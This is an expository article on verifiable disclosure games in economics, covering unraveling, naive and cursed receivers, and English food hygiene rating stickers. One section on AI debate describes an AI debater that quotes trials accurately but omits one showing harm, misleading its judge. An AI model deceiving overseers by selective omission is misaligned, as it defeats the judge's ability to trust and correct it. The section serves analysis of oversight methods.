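# Verifiable disclosure games: why skeptical receivers force full disclosure, and what happens when receivers are naive

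## Games in which a sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie

A verifiable disclosure game models communication between a sender who has evidence and a receiver who would like to see it. The sender can show or withhold the evidence but cannot forge it. Economists have studied these games since the late 1970s, mostly to understand what sellers tell buyers. The central question is what the receiver should infer when the sender stays silent.

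In England, a food safety officer from the local authority inspects each restaurant and rates its hygiene from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good). The restaurant gets a sticker showing its rating, and the owner may choose whether to display it on the door. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research for a general audience, lists three options for a restaurant with a middling rating: reveal it, lie about it, or say nothing. Lying is risky when truth-in-advertising laws punish false claims and customers can look up the true rating, as they can in England on a public website. The owner is left to choose between showing the sticker and withholding it.

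The owner is the sender, who chooses which evidence to show. The customer is the receiver, who sees that evidence and then decides whether to eat there. The rating is the state, the fact that the sender knows and the receiver wants to know. The sticker is a verifiable message, which the sender can send only if it is true. A verifiable message can still be vague or incomplete. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a one-ounce diamond, whose seller may say that it weighs at least half an ounce but not that it weighs two. Much sales talk cannot be verified. For example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended and how many malpractice suits he faces, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world.

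Real stickers only roughly fit the definition. In the autumn of 2025, auditors for the Food Standards Agency, which regulates the rating scheme, visited 413 English outlets with ratings of 0 to 2. They found stickers at 71 of them, and only one showed the current rating. Most of the others seemed to date from an earlier inspection. In the agency's main audit, which covers outlets of every rating, 95% of the English outlets with a sticker showed the right number. "Cannot lie" is therefore a fair approximation for the trade as a whole, but a poor one for low-rated outlets, which have the most to hide.

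A customer's prior belief is the probability she gives to each state before she sees any message. Under Bayesian updating, her new probability for a state is proportional to its prior probability times the chance that a sender in that state would have sent the message she saw. About 77% of the outlets in the agency's 2025 survey, which also covered Wales and Northern Ireland, held a 5. In England, 19% of the outlets with a 5 showed no sticker, as did 30% of outlets overall. If the 77% holds for England too, the chance that an outlet with no sticker holds a 5 is roughly 0.77 × 0.19 / 0.30, or about 49%. A missing sticker should therefore lower the customer's estimate of the outlet's hygiene, but it is far from proof that the kitchen is dirty. How much her estimate should fall depends on how often restaurants with each rating display their stickers.

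### The five-state game

A simplified game is easier to reason about than real ratings. The state is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender learns the state and either reports it truthfully, at no cost, or stays silent. The receiver sees the report or the silence and guesses the state, and the guess may be a fraction.

The receiver wants to guess the state accurately and loses (g − s)², where g is the guess and s is the state. The best guess is therefore the average of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. The sender wants g to be as high as possible, whatever s is. Both sides know all of this, including that the sender has seen the state. Without any information about the state, the receiver's best guess is 3. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game of this form in a laboratory, where senders disclosed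 favorable information and withheld unfavorable information.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone. Suppose the receiver expects only senders with a 1 or a 2 to stay silent. Bayesian updating puts equal weight on 1 and 2, so the best guess after silence is 1.5. But a sender with a 2 would rather report it and get a guess of 2, so these plans are not an equilibrium. Plans in which every sender above 1 reports do form an equilibrium, for reasons given in the next section.

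This definition lets in some odd cases. A buyer could resolve to ignore whatever the salesman reports, as Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, points out, and the salesman might as well then report nothing of use. In the five-state game the receiver would always guess 3, the sender would always stay silent, and neither would gain by changing alone. Yet nobody who has just seen proof of a 5 would go on guessing 3. Milgrom therefore uses a stricter notion, the sequential equilibrium of the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. It has three conditions in his model:

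- The receiver's response to every possible report, even one that the sender never makes in practice, is the best response given what the receiver concludes from it.
- The sender picks the most profitable report among the true ones.
- The receiver's conclusions match the way the sender actually behaves.

Milgrom's game is broader than the five-state one. His salesman has several pieces of data, and a report is a set of possible values that must contain the true one. In that notation, a sender who reports a 4 names the set {4}, while a silent sender names {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which is true but rules nothing out. Milgrom also allows reports in between, such as a claim that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, and his buyer may conclude more than the words strictly imply, perhaps that the product only just meets it. The five-state game leaves out these partial reports but keeps Milgrom's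 assumption, which he admits is extreme, that the receiver can tell when the sender is withholding something. In the five-state game, everybody knows that the sender has the one relevant fact, so the sender cannot claim not to know it.

### Cheap talk, costly signaling and Bayesian persuasion

Economists have other standard models of an informed sender and an uninformed receiver, and results from one often fail in another.

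In cheap talk, messages don't directly affect payoffs and may be false. An example is an owner telling passers-by that the kitchen is spotless. If senders in the five-state game could claim any number they liked, all of them would claim 5, so the claim would carry no information and the guess would stay at 3. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey information when the two sides' interests are closer, but here the sender wants a high guess regardless of the truth.

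In costly signaling, a message is credible because it costs bad types more than good ones. The classic example is Michael Spence's 1973 account of higher education, in which talented workers buy more schooling than others to show employers that they are talented. Employers infer talent from the degree, although it doesn't document talent, because weaker students would have found it too expensive to earn. Disclosure doesn't require this difference in cost, since a restaurant rated 2 cannot obtain a current sticker showing a 5 at any price.

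Grossman also contrasts his model with Spence's later model of warranties as signals, in which buyers need to know how warranties and quality are related across the market. Grossman's buyer may never have dealt with the seller before and has to infer what silence means purely from the seller's motives, which takes considerable reasoning.

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a disclosure rule before learning the state. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, mention a school's choice of grading policy. Suppose that students' ability runs from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and that employers hire anyone whose expected ability is at least 4. If the school publishes exact marks, employers hire the 4s and 5s, or 40% of its students. If it commits to giving a plain "pass" to everyone from 3 up, employers hire 60%, because the average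 ability of students who pass is exactly 4. The school needs the commitment because, if it could decide whom to pass after seeing the marks, it would also pass the 1s and 2s, and employers would stop trusting the pass.

Fréchette and his co-authors fit cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion into one framework with two settings. The first is whether the sender can lie. The second is ρ, the probability that the receiver's message comes from a plan the sender announced in advance rather than one the sender could secretly revise after learning the state. With ρ = 0, the game is cheap talk if the sender can lie and verifiable disclosure if the sender cannot. With ρ = 1 and a sender who can lie, it is Bayesian persuasion.

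More commitment should increase the information that gets through when senders can lie, because it makes their messages believable, but reduce it when they cannot. With commitment, a sender who cannot lie can promise to stay silent in good states too, and silence is then weaker evidence of a bad state. In the five-state game, the sender cannot commit and decides what to disclose after seeing the state.

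### Lemons, takeovers and disclosure laws

The disclosure game grew out of a problem George Akerlof described in 1970. In his used-car market, sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars keep them, and the bad cars, or "lemons", remain on the market. In *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, Viscusi (1978) considered the case where above-average sellers certify their quality instead of leaving the market. He took his examples from labor markets and wrote that certification "unravels from the top down", and economists still call the process unraveling.

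Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied company takeovers, where the law may require a bidder to state why it wants the shares. A year later Grossman extended the result to a seller with no competitors, no history with the buyers and no future dealings with them. He chose this case because the lone seller of a new product has the best chance of misleading people, whereas good sellers in a market with free entry have an obvious reason to set themselves apart from bad ones. Milgrom's paper of the same year put the argument in game-theoretic form and introduced the term "persuasion games" for situations in which interested parties provide information to a decision-maker. Grossman and Milgrom each cite the other's working paper for essentially the same argument.

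Grossman wanted to know what a law requiring sellers to disclose information adds when fraud law already forbids them to lie. He concluded that it adds nothing if disclosure is free and buyers reason well, because sellers will volunteer the facts to buyers who would otherwise assume the worst. He thought a broad disclosure law could even do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits bury important facts among unimportant ones.

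He acknowledged, however, that a disclosure law may help when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the countless possible defects of a house. He also told readers to view the policy conclusion "with extreme caution", because the theorem fails once disclosure is costly. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, returned to the role of regulation and also asked whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing costs them money.

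Wales has required food outlets to display their hygiene ratings since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016. In late 2025, auditors found stickers at 95% and 92% of outlets there, with little difference between high and low ratings. In England, where display is voluntary, 81% of outlets with a 5 showed a sticker, compared with 51% of those with a 4 and 29% of those with a 3. Of the 20 English outlets in the main audit with a 2 or less, one did. Outlets with higher ratings were more likely to display them, which fits the theory, but fewer did so than the theory predicts. If customers assumed the worst about every outlet without a sticker, those with a 4 would have a strong reason to show it, yet about half do not.

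In March the Food Standards Agency (2026) announced a reform programme whose proposals are to include mandatory display in England. The programme had not yet begun its detailed design phase in September, according to Antcliffe (2026) in *Future of Food Regulation report to the FSA Board*.

### AI debate and its judge

AI debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems in which two systems argue for rival answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. The debaters are the senders, and they may know far more about the question than the judge, who is the receiver. The right answer is the state, and a quotation that the judge can check against its source is a verifiable message. Checking quotations stops a debater from inventing evidence but not from leaving evidence out. For example, if the question is whether a drug is safe, a debater could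 accurately quote two trials that found no harm and omit a third that found harm. A judge who takes the quotations at face value would then get the answer wrong.

The judge might wonder why the debater stopped at two trials, just as a wary customer wonders why a restaurant has no rating on its door. Or the opposing debater might bring up the third trial, and the argument that honesty wins in debate relies on opponents doing this. Restaurants have no opponent who announces their ratings. Milgrom did have contests between opponents in mind in 1981, though. He hoped persuasion games would help to answer, among other questions, how well an adversary system, such as a courtroom, informs the people who have to decide.

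## Why skeptical receivers force full disclosure

Suppose every sender in the five-state game plans to stay silent. Silence then carries no information, and the receiver guesses 3. A sender with a 5 can raise the guess to 5 by reporting, and a sender with a 4 can raise it to 4, so both will report. A sender with a 3 gets a guess of 3 either way.

The receiver can work this out too. Only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 would still be silent, so the receiver's guess after silence falls to 2. A sender with a 3 now has a reason to report. That lowers the average among silent senders to 1.5, so a sender with a 2 reports as well. Only senders with a 1 remain, so a receiver who hears nothing guesses 1, and a sender with a 1 neither gains nor loses by reporting.

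Both sides can work through the steps of this process, called unraveling, before anyone makes a move. A different prior changes the number of steps but not the end point. If 96% of senders had a 5 and 1% had each of the lower numbers, the receiver's guess when everyone stayed silent would be 4.9, and a sender with a 4 would prefer to say nothing. But the 5s would still report, because 5 is higher than 4.9, and without them the average among silent senders would drop to 2.5.

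### The general result

The steps above show how one plan fails, and the following argument shows that every plan except full disclosure fails. If senders in two or more states sometimes stayed silent in an equilibrium of the five-state game, the guess after silence would be a weighted average of those states, so it would be lower than the highest of them. But the sender in that highest state could then get a better guess by reporting it, so this could not be an equilibrium.

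So senders can be silent in at most one state, and that state has to be 1. If only senders in state 3 were silent, for example, the receiver would guess 3 after silence, and senders in states 1 and 2 would stop reporting. Even if senders in state 1 also report, the receiver would have to guess 1 if a sender were silent, or those in state 1 would stop reporting.

The result does not depend on having five states or on their being equally likely. In the survey *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) prove it for any finite number of states and a sender who can prove any true fact. The sender in the highest state must get the highest guess, since otherwise that sender would prove the state. That sender's message must also be one that nobody else could truthfully send, or senders in lower states would copy it. The sender in the second-highest state therefore cannot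 pass for the highest, and would prove the state if the guess were below its true value. The same reasoning applies to each lower state in turn, so the receiver's guess equals the true state in every equilibrium.

Milgrom has a shorter proof that doesn't go through the states one by one. No sender will accept a guess below the true state, because the sender can always report the state in full. A receiver who updates correctly is right on average, so in the five-state game the guesses must average 3, as the states do. Since no guess is too low and the average is right, no guess can be too high.

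### Vague messages

If senders can name any set of states that contains the true one, as in Milgrom's game, a sender with a 4 has sixteen true messages to choose from, including {4}, {4, 5}, {2, 4} and silence.

Suppose the true state is 4 and the receiver always guesses the lowest state in the set the sender reports. Then {4} and {4, 5} both lead to a guess of 4, {2, 4} leads to a guess of 2, and silence leads to a guess of 1. The message has to be true, so it must include 4, and the guess cannot be higher than 4. To get a guess of 4, the sender has to rule out 1, 2 and 3, but ruling out 5 as well makes no difference.

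Each sender therefore sends some version of "at least s", where s is the true state. A receiver who makes the seemingly uncharitable assumption that the lowest state consistent with the message is the true one is always right, because a sender who could prove a higher state would have done so. Senders disclose this much because they expect the receiver to be skeptical, and their doing so confirms the receiver's belief.

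If a more generous receiver answered {2, 4, 5} with a guess of 3, every sender with a 2 would send that message and get a guess above the true value. As Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, the receiver must therefore be skeptical in every equilibrium, even about messages that nobody sends. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) extends the idea to a sender who gathers information in private. It shows that if such a sender can prove news better than the receiver's prior, the receiver takes the most skeptical view of every message that senders actually use, and learns everything the sender found out.

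Full disclosure doesn't require precise messages. The seller of Grossman's one-ounce diamond has to prove only that it weighs at least an ounce, and the buyer will infer that it weighs no more. According to Ben-Porath and his co-authors, the exact requirement is that every sender can prove a fact that rules out every state lower than the true one. If senders could prove only upper limits, such as "at most 4", a sender with a 1 could make every claim that a better sender could make, and the receiver would go on guessing 3.

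### What the proof takes for granted

The result rests on six premises, and the five-state game is small enough to show what happens without each of them.

Full disclosure requires the receiver to know that the sender has seen the state. Suppose instead that half of all senders have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. They always stay silent, so a sender with evidence of a low state can stay silent too without revealing it. Of every ten senders, five have no evidence and an average state of 3, one has evidence of a 1, and one has evidence of a 2. If these seven stay silent and the other three disclose, the receiver guesses 18/7, or about 2.6, when a sender is silent. This is an equilibrium because senders with a 1 or a 2 would get a lower guess by disclosing, and senders with a 3 or more would get a lower guess by staying silent.

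Full disclosure requires that reporting reduce the sender's payoff by little or nothing. If reporting takes away 1.2 points, a sender with a 2 will never report. Even if the receiver treats silence as a 1, the sender gets 1 by staying silent and only 0.8 (2 minus 1.2) by reporting.

Full disclosure also requires senders to have the right evidence. Suppose that senders with a 4 have lost their certificates. They have to stay silent, which raises the average among silent senders enough that the 2s prefer silence too. In equilibrium the 1s, 2s and 4s are all silent, the receiver guesses about 2.3 for them, and only the 3s and 5s report. The 1s and 2s gain at the expense of the 4s, who cannot prove their state.

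The argument for full disclosure assumes that the sender always wants a higher guess. If senders instead want to look average, each wants a guess as close to 3 as possible. When they all stay silent, the receiver guesses 3, so none of them has a reason to report and complete silence is an equilibrium.

Full disclosure can fail even when every sender has a clear motive, if the receiver doesn't know what that motive is. Suppose half the senders want a high guess, half want a low one, and the receiver can't tell them apart. Those who want a high guess hide a 1 or a 2, and those who want a low guess hide a 4 or a 5. The average of 1, 2, 4 and 5 is 3, so the receiver guesses 3 after silence, and all of these senders do better than if they had reported. No guess after silence would make every sender report. A sender who has a 1 and wants a high guess would report only if the receiver guessed 1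 after silence, but then every sender with a higher number who wants a low guess would stay silent.

Finally, the receiver has to reason correctly about silence. A naive receiver who learns nothing from it guesses 3, and the 1s and 2s stay hidden. A receiver who realizes that the 4s and 5s would have reported, but stops there, guesses 2 and still overrates the 1s. Senders have to follow the chain of reasoning too. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) tests the suggestion that unraveling stalls in experiments because senders do not reason far enough. If some 3s don't see why they should report, a guess of 1 after silence is too low, and a sophisticated receiver should guess higher.

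Some of these failures are worse than others. When senders want to look average, full disclosure is still an equilibrium, alongside complete silence. If the receiver treats silence as a 1, which is as far from average as a state can be, no sender gains by hiding. When the receiver doesn't know which way the sender leans, the five-state game has no fully disclosing equilibrium. Much of the theory since 1981 has been about distinguishing these two situations.

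### Which senders want to pass for which

Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended Milgrom's result to senders whose favorite outcome depends on what they know. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, then found a condition that covers these cases and many others. The condition can be drawn as a diagram of the states. An arrow runs from 2 to 4 if a sender with a 2 would rather have the receiver believe 4 than the truth, and the same rule applies to every other pair.

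When a message leaves several states open, the skeptical receiver looks for one with no arrow coming in from any of the others. No sender in those other states would want to pass for it, and Hagenbach and her co-authors call it a worst case type. In the original five-state game, all the arrows point upward, so the worst case type is the lowest state in the set. When senders want to look average, it is the state in the set farthest from 3. If the receiver assumes the worst case type, no sender has a reason to be vague.

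The approach fails when the arrows form a cycle. Suppose the only states are 1 and 5, and the sender wants a high guess in state 1 and a low guess in state 5. If the receiver takes silence to mean one of these states, the sender in the other state stays silent. If she guesses something in between, the sender stays silent in both states, because he prefers that guess to the truth.

If the arrows form no cycle, every message has a worst-case type. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that a fully disclosing equilibrium then exists if and only if each sender can always prove some fact for which their true type is the worst case. This condition generalizes the requirement that a diamond seller be able to prove that a diamond weighs "at least an ounce". The result also covers games in which several informed people talk before they act, such as experts and legislators before a vote.

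Crawford and Sobel's adviser, for example, passes the test. He always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. When the state is 2, he might want the receiver to believe it is 3 but not 5, so he doesn't simply want the highest guess. But he never wants the receiver to believe the state is lower than it is, so his arrows cannot form a circle. Given suitable evidence, he can disclose everything in equilibrium, whereas cheap talk would convey only part of his information.

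A circle doesn't always rule out full disclosure. In another of their examples, an adviser knows whether policy A or policy B is better for the receiver, and also privately favors one of them. An adviser who favors A but has evidence for B wants to pass for one with evidence for A, and an adviser with the opposite bias and evidence wants the reverse. The receiver therefore cannot attribute silence to any single type of adviser. But she can also keep the status quo. Full disclosure is possible if she prefers the status quo to picking a policy at random and if every adviser prefers even the less favored policy to the status quo. She can then respond to silence by keeping the status quo, which makes silence unprofitable even when she is completely unsure which type of adviser is silent.

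The diagram helps predict outcomes in the laboratory. In *Communication with evidence in the lab*, Hagenbach and Perez (2018) found that receivers did better when the game's diagram had no circles, and senders did better when it had them.

### Receivers with few choices

The condition on arrows guarantees that a fully disclosing equilibrium exists, but there may be others. The uniqueness of full disclosure in the original game depends on the receiver being able to guess any number, so that a slightly better impression always leads to a slightly higher guess.

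Now suppose the receiver can only buy or not buy, and buys whenever she expects a state above 2.5. If all senders are silent, she expects a 3 and buys. The sender with a 5 could prove it, but would make the same sale either way. No sender gains by disclosing, so those with a 1 or 2 sell their products too. A customer deciding whether to enter a restaurant is in roughly this position. If most people will walk in without seeing a sticker, an owner with a 4 has little reason to put one up.

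Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, since a receiver who assumed the worst about silence would buy only from senders who proved a 3 or more. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, work out what else is possible when the receiver has a limited number of actions. Consider any plan that leads the receiver to one definite action in each state. It can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

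- In every state, the sender does at least as well as by proving the state.
- The receiver is willing to take each action knowing only that she is in one of the states where the plan calls for it.

The receiver is still skeptical and assumes the worst about any message outside the plan, but this no longer forces good senders to separate from bad ones.

Senders may be able to hide a lot. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) give the example of a product whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. If the seller earns 1 from the product with the add-on and 0.5 from the product alone, then under full disclosure half of all products sell and the average profit is 0.375. In the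 seller's best equilibrium, three-quarters sell and the average profit is about 0.56.

The seller achieves this by sorting products into groups by quality and disclosing only the group. One group combines products above 11/16 with poor products between 1/4 and 5/16. Its average quality is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle. Another group contains products between 5/16 and 11/16, which average 1/2 and sell without the add-on. A seller with a product in this middle group can't gain by proving its exact quality, because none of these products reaches 3/4.

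The unraveling argument still limits which products a seller can group together. If the product alone earned 0.6, a seller who could commit to a grouping in advance would put some products above 3/4 in the middle group. Without commitment, a seller with one of those products would prove its quality and sell the bundle instead.

When a game has both silent and fully disclosing equilibria, it isn't obvious which to expect. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) argue in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* that some of the fully disclosing ones depend on an implausible reading of silence. In their example, a centrist incumbent knows whether conditions favor a left-wing or a right-wing challenger, and the two cases are equally likely. The voter gets 1 from the challenger whom conditions favor, 0 from the other challenger and 0.9 from the incumbent. If the incumbent stays silent and the voter remains uncertain,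 the incumbent wins. The voter can learn the truth only by treating silence as strong evidence for one side, for example that conditions favor the left. That reading is implausible because the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases.

Gieczewski and Titova reject an equilibrium if some group of senders could announce a different plan that only they are able and willing to join, and that would benefit them all if the receiver understood it correctly. In the election, this rules out every equilibrium except silence. In the original five-state game, full disclosure survives because the highest member of any group would lose by being judged together with the rest. So they object to skepticism only when it treats silence as bad news and nothing about the senders' motives makes it so.

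### Receivers who set the terms afterwards

Unraveling also fails when the receiver can use what she learns against the sender. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) consider a sender who is a buyer and can prove how much a product is worth to him before the receiver, a monopolist, sets the price. If he proves that the product is worth 4, the monopolist charges 4 and he gains nothing from the purchase.

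Suppose a seller has no costs and each buyer's value for the product is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If buyers disclose nothing, the seller's best price is 3, which three buyers in five will pay. Buyers with values of 4 and 5 gain 1 and 2, and would lose those gains by proving their values. Partial disclosure can be better for both sides. Suppose buyers with a value of 1 or 2 prove "at most 2" and the others prove "at least 3". The seller still charges the high group 3. The best prices for the low group are 1 and 2, which earn the same revenue. If the seller charges 1, everyone buys, buyers with a value of 2 gain 1, and average revenue per buyer rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

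Skepticism also supports this equilibrium, but here it means assuming the highest value, because a buyer is worst off when the seller thinks she will pay the most. If a buyer unexpectedly refuses to disclose, the seller assumes her value is 5 and charges 5.

Ali and colleagues show that such games can have a very wide range of outcomes. With a continuous range of types, an equilibrium without commitment can at least approximate any pair of average payoffs that the sender and receiver could reach if the sender committed to a disclosure rule in advance. They assume that the sender never gains by revealing everything, that each message has a worst-case type, and that the receiver's best responses satisfy a continuity condition.

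One application is insurance, where a monopolist could use a customer's genetic test to set the premium. A 2008 US law stopped health insurers from basing contracts on such tests, partly out of worry that customers would feel compelled to disclose them. In the model, allowing disclosure can leave customers better or worse off, depending on the equilibrium. Grossman's case for leaving disclosure to the market doesn't apply here, where the informed side gains nothing from full disclosure.

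### Reading evidence and reading silence

The classical theorem assumes that the receiver correctly interprets the evidence she is shown, so that proof of a 4 leads her to guess 4, and that she also draws the right conclusion when evidence is missing.

Unraveling starts when the receiver reads evidence. If the receiver ignored proof, as Milgrom's stubborn buyer does, a sender with a hygiene rating of 5 would have no reason to show it. Reading evidence requires little knowledge of the sender, since a hygiene sticker means the same thing whoever displays it. To interpret silence, however, a customer has to know that a rating exists, that the owner could have shown it, and what owners with each rating would choose to do. She might work this out from their motives, or learn from experience that kitchens without stickers tend to be worse.

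In the five-state game, we can measure how much the receiver gains from using evidence and from interpreting silence correctly. Her loss is the squared distance between her guess and the state. If she learns nothing, she guesses 3 every time, and her average loss is 2. If she uses evidence but infers nothing from silence, senders with a 4 or a 5 report, and she still guesses 3 for everyone else. Her average loss falls to 1, all of it from the hidden 1s and 2s. If she also interprets silence correctly, her average loss falls to 0.

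Lacking the second ability does much more harm when messages can be vague. Suppose the receiver understands which states a message rules out but treats the remaining ones as equally likely. She would respond to "at least 3" by guessing 4, while a skeptical receiver would guess 3. A sender with a 1 can now send {1, 4, 5} and get a guess of about 3.3, which is higher than silence would get. A sender with a 2 can send {2, 4, 5} and get about 3.7, a sender with a 3 can get 4, and a sender with a 4 can get 4.5. Only senders with a 5 get an accurate guess. The receiver's average loss is about 1.9, nearly as high as if she had seen no evidence, even though every message was true and she never misread what it ruled out.

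## Receivers who do not read silence as bad news

A naive receiver believes the evidence she sees but infers nothing from what is missing. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2018) define her as a receiver who starts from her prior, rules out every state in which the sender could not have sent the message, and keeps the relative odds of the remaining states unchanged. The sender can stay silent in any state, so silence rules out nothing and her guess stays at 3.

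A sophisticated receiver bases their guess on which senders stay silent, so they don't always assume the worst. If there are enough naive receivers that senders of types 1 and 2 both stay silent, a receiver will guess too low if they assume silence means type 1.

### How naive receivers stop unraveling

Suppose the state is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and a share c of receivers is naive. The sender wants the receivers' average guess of the state to be as high as possible. It can either report the exact state or stay silent, and it cannot tell which receivers are naive.

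If every sender below some cutoff t stays silent, naive receivers guess 1/2 after silence and sophisticated ones guess t/2. The sender whose state is exactly t must be indifferent between reporting, which earns a guess of t, and staying silent:

t = c/2 + (1 − c)t/2

Solving for t gives t = c/(1 + c), the cutoff that Deversi and colleagues use. The lowest half of senders hide if all receivers are naive, the lowest third if half are, and the lowest eleventh if one in ten is. All senders disclose only if no receivers are naive (c = 0).

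Even a few naive receivers matter because some senders have states barely above 0. If one receiver in ten is naive, silence earns an average guess of at least 0.05, even if sophisticated receivers guess 0, so a sender with a state of 0.02 does better by staying silent. Once such senders stay silent, sophisticated receivers raise their guess above 0. This makes silence attractive to senders with slightly higher states, and the process stops when all senders with states below about 0.09 stay silent.

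### Why a few coarse grades protect disclosure

Full disclosure is more robust to naive receivers in the five-state game. If only senders with a 1 stay silent, sophisticated receivers guess 1 and naive ones guess 3, so silence earns 1 + 2c on average, where c is the share of naive receivers. A sender with a 2 is willing to report if this is at most 2, which requires c to be at most 1/2.

If senders with a 2 also stay silent, sophisticated receivers raise their guess to 1.5, and a silent sender earns 1.5 + 1.5c. A sender with a 2 is then willing to stay silent if c is at least 1/3. Senders with a 3 still report as long as some receivers are sophisticated.

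Both outcomes are therefore possible when c is between 1/3 and 1/2. With 40% of receivers naive, a silent sender earns 1.8 if receivers expect the 2s to report, and 2.1 if they expect the 2s to hide. Sellers in two markets with the same customers could disclose different amounts.

With discrete grades, a sender in state 2 stays silent only if naive receivers raise the average guess after silence at least a full point above the worst state, whereas in the continuous game even a tiny rise is enough to keep some senders silent. With n equally likely states numbered from 1 to n, disclosure by everyone above 1 is an equilibrium if c is at most 2/(n − 1). This limit is 50% with five states, about 22% with ten and about 2% with a hundred. A regulator who rounds detailed inspection scores into a few grades therefore gives businesses just above the bottom less reason to stay silent, although customers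 lose the detail within each grade.

Even in the five-state game, naive receivers don't learn everything. The 1s now strictly prefer silence, and naive receivers mistake them for 3s.

A high average also encourages hiding, because naive receivers assume that a silent sender is average. If 96% of senders have a 5 and 1% have each lower number, naive receivers guess 4.9 after silence, and the share of naive receivers at which the 2s are no longer certain to report falls from a half to about a quarter. English restaurants are in a similar position. If about 77% of outlets have a 5, a naive customer who sees no sticker expects better than a 4, unless the remaining outlets average less than 0.7. An owner with a 4 would do better not to show it to her. This could be part of the reason only about half of English outlets with a 4 display their stickers.

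### Who gains and who loses

In the continuous game, every silent sender gets an average guess of t. A silent sender with state s therefore gains t − s compared with full disclosure. The worst sender gains the most, and senders at or above the cutoff get the same as under full disclosure.

If receivers pay what they guess a product is worth, senders' overall gain from hiding quality comes entirely from the naive receivers. When half of receivers are naive, the naive ones pay 1/2 for hidden products that are worth 1/6 on average. Sophisticated receivers pay 1/6 for the same products, so they overpay for some and underpay for others but break even on average.

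Sophisticated receivers lose some accuracy when others are naive. If half of the receivers in the five-state game are naive and the 1s and 2s hide, a sophisticated receiver's average squared error is 0.1, compared with 0 under full disclosure, and a naive receiver's is 1. Sophisticated receivers partly protect naive ones, because their low guesses after silence lead better senders to disclose. In the continuous game, a naive receiver faces a silent sender half of the time if everybody is naive, but only one time in eleven if nine in ten receivers are sophisticated.

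These calculations leave out prices. Ispano and Schwardmann (2018), in *Competition over Cursed Consumers*, let the seller set one price for everybody. Suppose a monopolist's product costs nothing to make and is worth either 5 or 1 to every buyer, with equal probability. A seller with a good product proves it and charges 5. A seller with a bad one can charge 1 and sell to everyone, or stay silent, charge 3 and sell only to naive buyers. Silence is more profitable if more than a third of buyers are naive. Naive buyers then pay 3 for something worth 1, while sophisticated buyers go without a product they would have bought for 1.

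With a monopolist, then, naive buyers are safer when there are fewer of them. Ispano and Schwardmann find that a second firm can reverse this. Suppose one firm's product is good and the other's is bad. To win over the naive buyers, who overrate its silent rival, the better firm would have to cut its price for everyone. If there are only a few naive buyers, the cut isn't worthwhile, and they overpay for the bad product. A campaign that educates some naive buyers can therefore leave the rest worse off. Even a campaign that educates all of them can hurt buyers as a group, because the better firm can charge more once nobody overrates its rival. If both products have the same quality, price competition protects all buyers.

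### Cursed equilibrium, level-k reasoning and coarse thinking

The definition of a naive receiver describes what she concludes but not how she reaches those conclusions. Economists have several explanations of her reasoning, which agree in the simplest case but differ in others.

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, begin with the "winner's curse", the tendency of winning bidders in auctions to pay too much because they overlook what the other bidders' low bids imply. They suppose that people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. When the 1s and 2s are silent in the five-state game, a fully cursed receiver knows that 40% of senders stay silent, but she thinks a sender with a 5 is as likely to be silent as a sender with a 1.

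Eyster and Rabin also use a used-car example. A car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer, and the price is fixed at $1,000. Only owners of worthless cars want to sell. A fully cursed buyer thinks half the cars for sale are good, so they value a car at $1,500 and buy it.

The degree of cursedness, χ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the receiver puts on her prior, with the remaining weight on the correct Bayesian answer. A receiver with χ = 1/2 would guess 2.25 when the 1s and 2s are silent, halfway between the prior mean of 3 and the correct answer of 1.5.

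Eyster and Rabin apply the idea to politicians who won't lie about their past but may refuse to discuss it. The state is the politician's age at the last indiscretion, scaled from 0 to 1, and the politician wants voters to guess low. Politicians whose state is below 1/(1 + χ) reveal it, and the others stay silent. This cutoff is one minus c/(1 + c), with χ in place of c, although χ is how cursed each voter is and c is the share of receivers who are fully naive.

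Senders who care only about the average guess behave the same way whether every receiver is half cursed or half of the receivers are fully naive. But in the five-state game, half-cursed receivers would all guess 2.25, while the mixed group would split between 1.5 and 3. If receivers buy only when they expect more than 2.5, no half-cursed receivers buy, but half of the mixed group do. Deversi and colleagues found two clusters of guesses in the laboratory, which fits the mixed group better.

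Cursed equilibrium doesn't fit disclosure games perfectly. Eyster and Rabin define it for games in which each player's available actions don't depend on what that player knows, but in a disclosure game a sender with a 2 cannot report a 4. Under the literal definition, a fully cursed receiver would also see no link between reports and states, so she would ignore proof of a 5. Eyster and Rabin rule this out by assuming that she believes what the sender proves. They therefore assume that people interpret evidence better than silence, without explaining why.

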